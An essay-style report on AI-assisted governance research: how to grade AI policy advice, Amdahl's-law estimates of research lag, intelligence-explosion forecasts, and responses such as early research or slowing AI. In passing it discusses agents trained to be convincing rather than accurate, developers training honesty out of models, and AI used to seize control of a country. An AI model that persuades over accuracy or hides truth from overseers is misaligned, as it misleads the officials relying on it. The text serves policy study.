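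Expert readers can also judge a whole piece of work without a rubric. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared pairs of literary excerpts, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. Three readers with graduate training in writing and about 20 general readers judged each pair. They had to explain their choices, and the researchers excluded anyone who rushed or used AI to write the explanations. This is a careful way to grade a task with no clear right answer, but the quality of fiction depends largely on readers' opinions, whereas a policy can fail even if its readers like it.

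It may also be difficult to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a professional document. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written research proposals and 72% of the human ones. Two AI reviewers identified every proposal correctly. Reviewers biased for or against AI could therefore act on that bias even in a test meant to be blind.

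Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, ran a test much closer to governance research. They took ten papers on Chinese social security, removed the policy recommendations and gave the rest of each paper to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Experts then compared the models' recommendations with the originals. The models were good at systematic policy design but had significant weaknesses in balancing the interests of different groups, dealing with complex social conditions and controlling financial risks. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o on every dimension.

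Both models are now far out of date, and ten papers is a small sample. The papers appeared in 2024, so some may have been in the training data for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. The models also received each paper's full analysis, which may have pointed towards particular recommendations. Above all, the experts judged proposals that nobody had carried out, so the test measured how well the models satisfied experts, not whether the proposed policies would have worked.

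### Whether judging is easier than producing

Expert grading is most useful when people can recognise good work they could not have produced, as they can with a finished sudoku. If this were true of policy advice, agents could write hundreds of proposals and officials could choose the best.

Critics of this idea cite counterexamples from mathematics and computing. Writing a program that obviously stops is easy, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. Multiplying two large prime numbers is also easy, but there is no known quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

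Supporters reply that a reviewer can reject a confusing program and ask for a simpler one, or insist on seeing the two prime numbers as well as their product. An official could likewise reject any advice whose reasoning is too hard to follow. But there may be no simple policy that is clearly good, and a government that rejects every complicated treaty may end up with no treaty.

Critics also point out that a reviewer has to search the whole work for a flaw that its author may have hidden in one place. Supporters answer that a second AI can do the searching, since a security hole in a large program is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once pointed out. Critics respond that confirming flaws one at a time never proves that none are left. They add that if reviewers sometimes fail to recognise a real flaw even when shown it, nobody will notice, so a lack of known examples proves little.

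In governance, a second AI would help more with some flaws than with others. If it pointed out that a draft chip rule might allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, a lawyer could read the clause and see the problem. If it objected that China would respond to the rule by restricting exports of rare metals, an official could not confirm that by reading anything, because the objection is a forecast. It may be as uncertain as the advice it criticises. An agent could make 50 such objections to every option, and the official would not know which to take seriously.

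### An experiment on transfer to governance

The essay *benchmarking real work* points out that few fuzzy tasks get into benchmarks, so rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that skill carries over to questions nobody can check. Measuring whether it carries over to governance would require a test where the experimenters know the answers but the agents and judges do not.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions for alignment research: work that a specialist can judge but an outsider can't, and research completed after a model's training data ends. Governance researchers could have agents predict the results of new studies of pilot schemes and natural experiments before those studies are published.

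The experiment could begin with two copies of the same model. One would train on checkable governance tasks, such as finding loopholes, classifying chips and forecasting votes. The other would get the same amount of training on programming. Both would then predict the results of the unpublished studies and write a policy recommendation for each case.

Suppose the governance training raised the first copy's score on the practised tasks from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that this copy then scored 56% on the unpublished studies, while the copy trained on programming scored 50%. The gain would be 30 points on the practised tasks and six on the unpublished studies, so a fifth of the improvement would have transferred. Researchers could calculate this share separately for effects after six months, two years and five years. If the share fell from a half to a fifth and then to nothing, there would be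 little reason to expect any transfer to questions even further from the training tasks.

Officials should also grade the recommendations before the studies' results come out. If their approval rose much faster than the agent's accuracy, the training would mainly have taught the agent to be convincing, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. Comparing each grader's scores with the results would also show how correlated the graders' errors were, and so how many independent opinions the panel amounted to.

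To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 390 questions for each copy, or fewer if both copies answered the same ones. There are probably not enough good studies of AI laws, so most of the questions would have to come from fields such as health, education and taxation. The researchers would then have to assume that skill in those fields carries over to AI policy, and even to a treaty among all the leading AI powers.

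## How long governance research would lag, and what that would change

If agents never learned to judge a treaty among the leading AI powers, people would have to keep doing that part of the work at their own speed. How much this matters depends on how far AI research gets in the meantime and how soon it produces agents that can do the rest of the work. The third disagreement between the four views is about the length of this lag, meaning the time researchers need to produce sound advice, not the time officials take to act on it.

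### How the slow share sets the pace

The earlier estimates of the overall speed-up from agents that work ten times faster used Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In its general form, if agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With agents that work 20 times faster, the law gives:

| Share of the work that agents can speed up | Overall speed-up when *s* is 20 | Limit, however fast the agents |
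|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.2 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 10 times |

Suppose agents can speed up 90% of AI research and 50% of governance research. These shares are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for governance research. A policy study that used to take 12 months would take 6.3, and in that time AI research would make as much progress as it used to make in 43 months. If agents could speed up 80% of governance research, the study would take 2.9 months, during which AI research would make about 20 months of progress at its old pace.

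The last column shows that faster agents would barely help a field in which half the work stays slow. Even agents that worked 1,000 times faster would raise its overall speed-up only from 1.9 to 2.0. Governance researchers would gain much more from agents that could do more kinds of work.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, but the mix may change. A think tank that used to interview 40 officials for a report might interview ten and have agents read thousands of public statements instead. The report would come out sooner but might be worse. Using a single value of *s* is also a simplification, even for AI research. OpenAI found in November 2026 that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

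### Why a short lag could still matter

Some people expect the lag to be short because automated AI research will soon produce systems that are good at everything, including policy analysis. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report on Anthropic, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

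Whether it compounds depends on two opposing trends. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, but improvements become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* measures the balance with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

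Something else may well prevent such an explosion. The same paper cites evidence that it is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and it is unclear whether they do. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other forecasters saw only an 18% chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They made that estimate before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

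To shorten the lag, faster AI research would also have to make agents better at governance research in particular. If Reed is right that the necessary data does not exist, a data centre full of AI researchers could not quickly make up for its absence, and the lag could last for years.

The other expectation is that the lag, however short, will cover the months in which people make choices that are hard to reverse. This is compatible with the first. Suppose that once AI can do AI research, it needs the equivalent of three more years of progress at the old pace before it can do governance research equally well:

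| Pace of AI progress | Length of the lag | AI progress during the lag, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 36 months | 3 years |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 3 years |
| Ten times as fast | 3.6 months | 3 years |

A faster pace shortens the lag without reducing the number of new AI systems that appear during it. People would have to study the same three years of developments in less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to ordinary technological change in a world where everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

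They also give an example of a choice that better advice could not later undo. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A superintelligent adviser might later know how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control the adviser.

### Doing governance research early

One response is to do the research now. An objection is that later AI will do it faster and better, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some subjects. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, work done without it today can make a difference only until then. They think the governance of nanotechnology can mostly wait for the same reason.

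They argue that other problems cannot wait, because some will arrive before AI can help with them and others involve early decisions that set the rules for a long time. For example, they expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty or building an institution can also take years, and even superintelligent AI might not shorten that much.

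Their most interesting reason is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two governments are racing to build superintelligence and each thinks it has an even chance. Suppose also that each values a share *x* of the world's power and resources at √*x*, so that going from nothing to 20% matters more than going from 80% to everything. Without a deal, each can expect a value of 0.5, because it will get either everything or nothing. If they agree that the winner will leave the loser 20%, each can expect

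0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67.

Both should therefore sign. Once one of them has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree. Researchers who designed such a deal after the race would be too late, however good their agents were. The weak point is enforcement, since a winner might break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very challenging.

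*Project Ideas* (2024), a list from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, includes proposals that others could work out in detail. One is a norm against any country starting an intelligence explosion alone, unless a rival has already started one or most other countries agree. Another is a worldwide limit on economic and technological growth, at perhaps five times its 2023 pace. A third is a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, drawn from all countries in proportion to their populations, to decide how to proceed once AI reaches a certain level.

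Forethought argues for early work on such norms because in many strategic situations, each party does what it expects the others to do. A proposal that is already familiar when a crisis begins can shape those expectations. But if researchers persuade governments that an intelligence explosion would bring enormous power, some governments may try harder to start one first. Forethought considers this a real risk but thinks it is better for the world to see what is coming.

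An early study is most valuable between its publication and the date when agents could produce a better one. If Lifland and colleagues are right about short timelines, a 12-month study begun in November 2026 could finish after superhuman AI researchers arrive. It would still be useful if governance research lagged far behind, or if it was about something that has to start early, such as a treaty.

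Early researchers also have to guess what future AI systems will be like. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the ideas of the following century, even if they had tried hard. This favours work that depends little on these guesses, such as developing methods of inspecting chips. It also favours preparing material for the agents. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data on important subjects and writing well-defined questions so that AI can help a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal in a fast transition.

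### Redirecting AI labour

Another response is to wait until AI research speeds up, and then use the agents that made it faster. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, proposed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Once there are clear signs that AI has automated nearly all AI research at a leading company, society might have six to 18 months before superintelligence. Cotra wants companies to spend as much of that time as possible using their agents to protect people from later systems. The agents could work on alignment, defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and better ways for groups to find the truth and reach compromises.

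Her argument is partly historical. Cars helped criminals escape, but they also helped the police chase them, and people who imagine the dangers of a new technology often overlook the defences it makes possible. She recognises that the window would be much narrower this time. There might be none if AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold.

Her more serious worry for governance is that the agents might have the wrong skills. She expects them to do worse the further a task is from software engineering and machine-learning research. AI for negotiation, moral philosophy and policy design "just may not be that good". She also points out that it is easy to train a model to write proposals readers approve of, but much harder to train it to carry out a plan over a year.

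If agents couldn't do half the work of governance research, then by Amdahl's law even a million redirected agents would less than double its pace. Cotra proposes having the agents work on their own weaknesses first. They will be very good at AI research by then, so people could direct them to build a model that is good at biodefence or moral philosophy. But the agents would still need some way to tell whether a new model was better at policy design.

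Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies never redirect much of their AI labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that AI will do more of their safety work, but in the interview she said none had really promised a particular amount. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety because its competitors were close behind. Governments would find it hard to require more, since inspectors would have to decide what counted as safety research. OpenAI has since reported that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That figure counts people's work, not agents', and does not cover governance.

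Outside funders could pay for some of the work instead. When she gave the interview, Cotra worked for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and more than 80% of its grant money went to salaries. She suggested that within a few years, most of it might go to AI systems that do the same kinds of work. Computing could become very expensive by then, so she proposed that a funder protect itself by owning chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia. A leading company might also refuse to sell access to its best models. Cotra expects companies to sell access to the best models at the start of this period because several of them are close competitors, but she is very unsure what would happen later.

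### Training for hard-to-check work first

Developers could also try to make AI good at hard-to-check work before it becomes much more capable in general. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses this for the case where people hand over nearly all safety research and strategy to AI. The aim is to make AI able to do that work earlier relative to when its other abilities become more dangerous. The skills needed include making good strategic decisions with little evidence and with results that arrive late or never.

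Redwood Research suggests training on tasks that need similar judgement but can be scored, such as forecasting and games in which the player is unsure how the world works. Developers could also pay experts for large amounts of advice and feedback. They could then measure which kinds of training carry over best to the hard questions and do more of those. This approach depends on training carrying over to those questions, and there is little evidence so far that it does.

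Companies will do some of this without encouragement. Many tasks that customers pay for, such as giving legal or business advice, are fairly hard to check, and a general method of training models to do them could help with governance too. But Redwood Research thinks commercial incentives will be insufficient, and its overall guess is that they will lead companies to solve a reasonable fraction of the problem. A company may find it easier to train on checkable tasks and hope that the skill transfers. Customers will soon notice if a model writes faulty code, but few will discover within a year that it gives poor advice about the next decade. Agents could end up specialised in AI research and a few profitable kinds of work, with skills that transfer poorly to the most important safety work until the agents were extremely capable.

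A company may also not want such a model, because an AI system that understood the situation well and was honest about it might tell people that its developer had been reckless. Redwood Research expects that this could tempt a company to train the honesty out, or to avoid giving the model good judgement on such subjects. In governance research, this would do the most damage to advice on how to regulate that company. A government could reduce the problem by paying for its own training and tests.

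The main objection is that skill at hard-to-check work may be inseparable from general ability. Governance offers few completed cases, so an agent might need to learn from a handful of examples as efficiently as a top human expert. An AI that efficient could also learn from millions of examples in other fields, far more than any person sees in a lifetime, and so could quickly surpass people there. AI would then become good at governance only once it was already superhuman at much else. Redwood Research guesses, though not confidently, that AI doesn't need to learn this efficiently because it could compensate with more data and its other strengths.

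### Tools for strategic awareness

People could also build AI tools that help human researchers understand what is happening, without waiting for agents that can do governance research alone. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three. The first is a forecasting service for vague questions, such as how good British AI will be in two years. It would turn the question into several precise ones, look for similar past cases and give probabilities. It would also explain how the precise questions differ from what the user meant.

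The second tool would explore scenarios. A user would describe a policy, and the program would simulate the consequences hundreds of times. In each run, AI models would make decisions for the main governments and companies, and another model would act as game master, determining their results. The program would then report the common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference. The third tool would analyse public information. Given a news story about a company's announcement, it would list the company's likely incentives and the evidence for each.

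All three would save researchers time, but some would be easier to improve than others. A forecasting tool can learn from whether its forecasts came true, but nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. Developers can test the scenario program on past events or compare its short-term predictions with those of good forecasters, but Forethought acknowledges that neither would fully show whether a scenario was realistic or merely coherent. If the game master consistently underestimated how strongly countries react to sanctions, hundreds of runs would all contain the same mistake.

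The tools would therefore be most reliable at the parts of governance research that agents already do best. Forethought warns that users might trust the answers too much, and that if more computing power keeps improving foresight, the richest organisations could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. It tentatively concludes that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people could use them. Publishing a record of which questions a tool answers well would help with overconfidence, but no such record would exist for the longest-term questions.

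### Slowing AI research

The remaining response is to slow AI research down. In the example with a 50% share, AI research made 43 months' worth of progress while governance researchers finished one study. If governments held AI research to twice its old pace, it would make about 13 months' worth in that time. This would work even if nobody found a better way to check policy advice or train agents to give it.

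Calls for such a slowdown grew during 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that the second sets out what AI legislation should include and describes steps that Anthropic has taken alone. Earlier, in August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood among AI companies to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that they had no formal agreement to slow down.

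An agreement would need a measure of speed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and has published figures over time for its own base models, the models produced by the first and largest stage of training. The measure is simple, but it would miss gains from later training and better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that such gains were equivalent to tripling the computing power for training every year. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still advance quickly.

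The main objection is that some developers would not slow down. A country that restrained its own companies could lose its lead to one that did not, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think regulation would probably need international agreement to be effective. They also suggest that a country with a large lead could give up some of it to be more cautious. Forethought says that verifying a joint slowdown is still a big open problem. Research on verification is also governance research, although engineers can test much of it.

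Slower AI research would also delay better agents for governance. A complete halt would give governance researchers more time, but they would have only the agents that already existed. For this reason, Cotra would rather stretch the transition from one year to ten or twenty than stop completely and restart later. She expects a sudden jump when a long pause ends, whereas gradual progress would provide more capable agents for protective work along the way.
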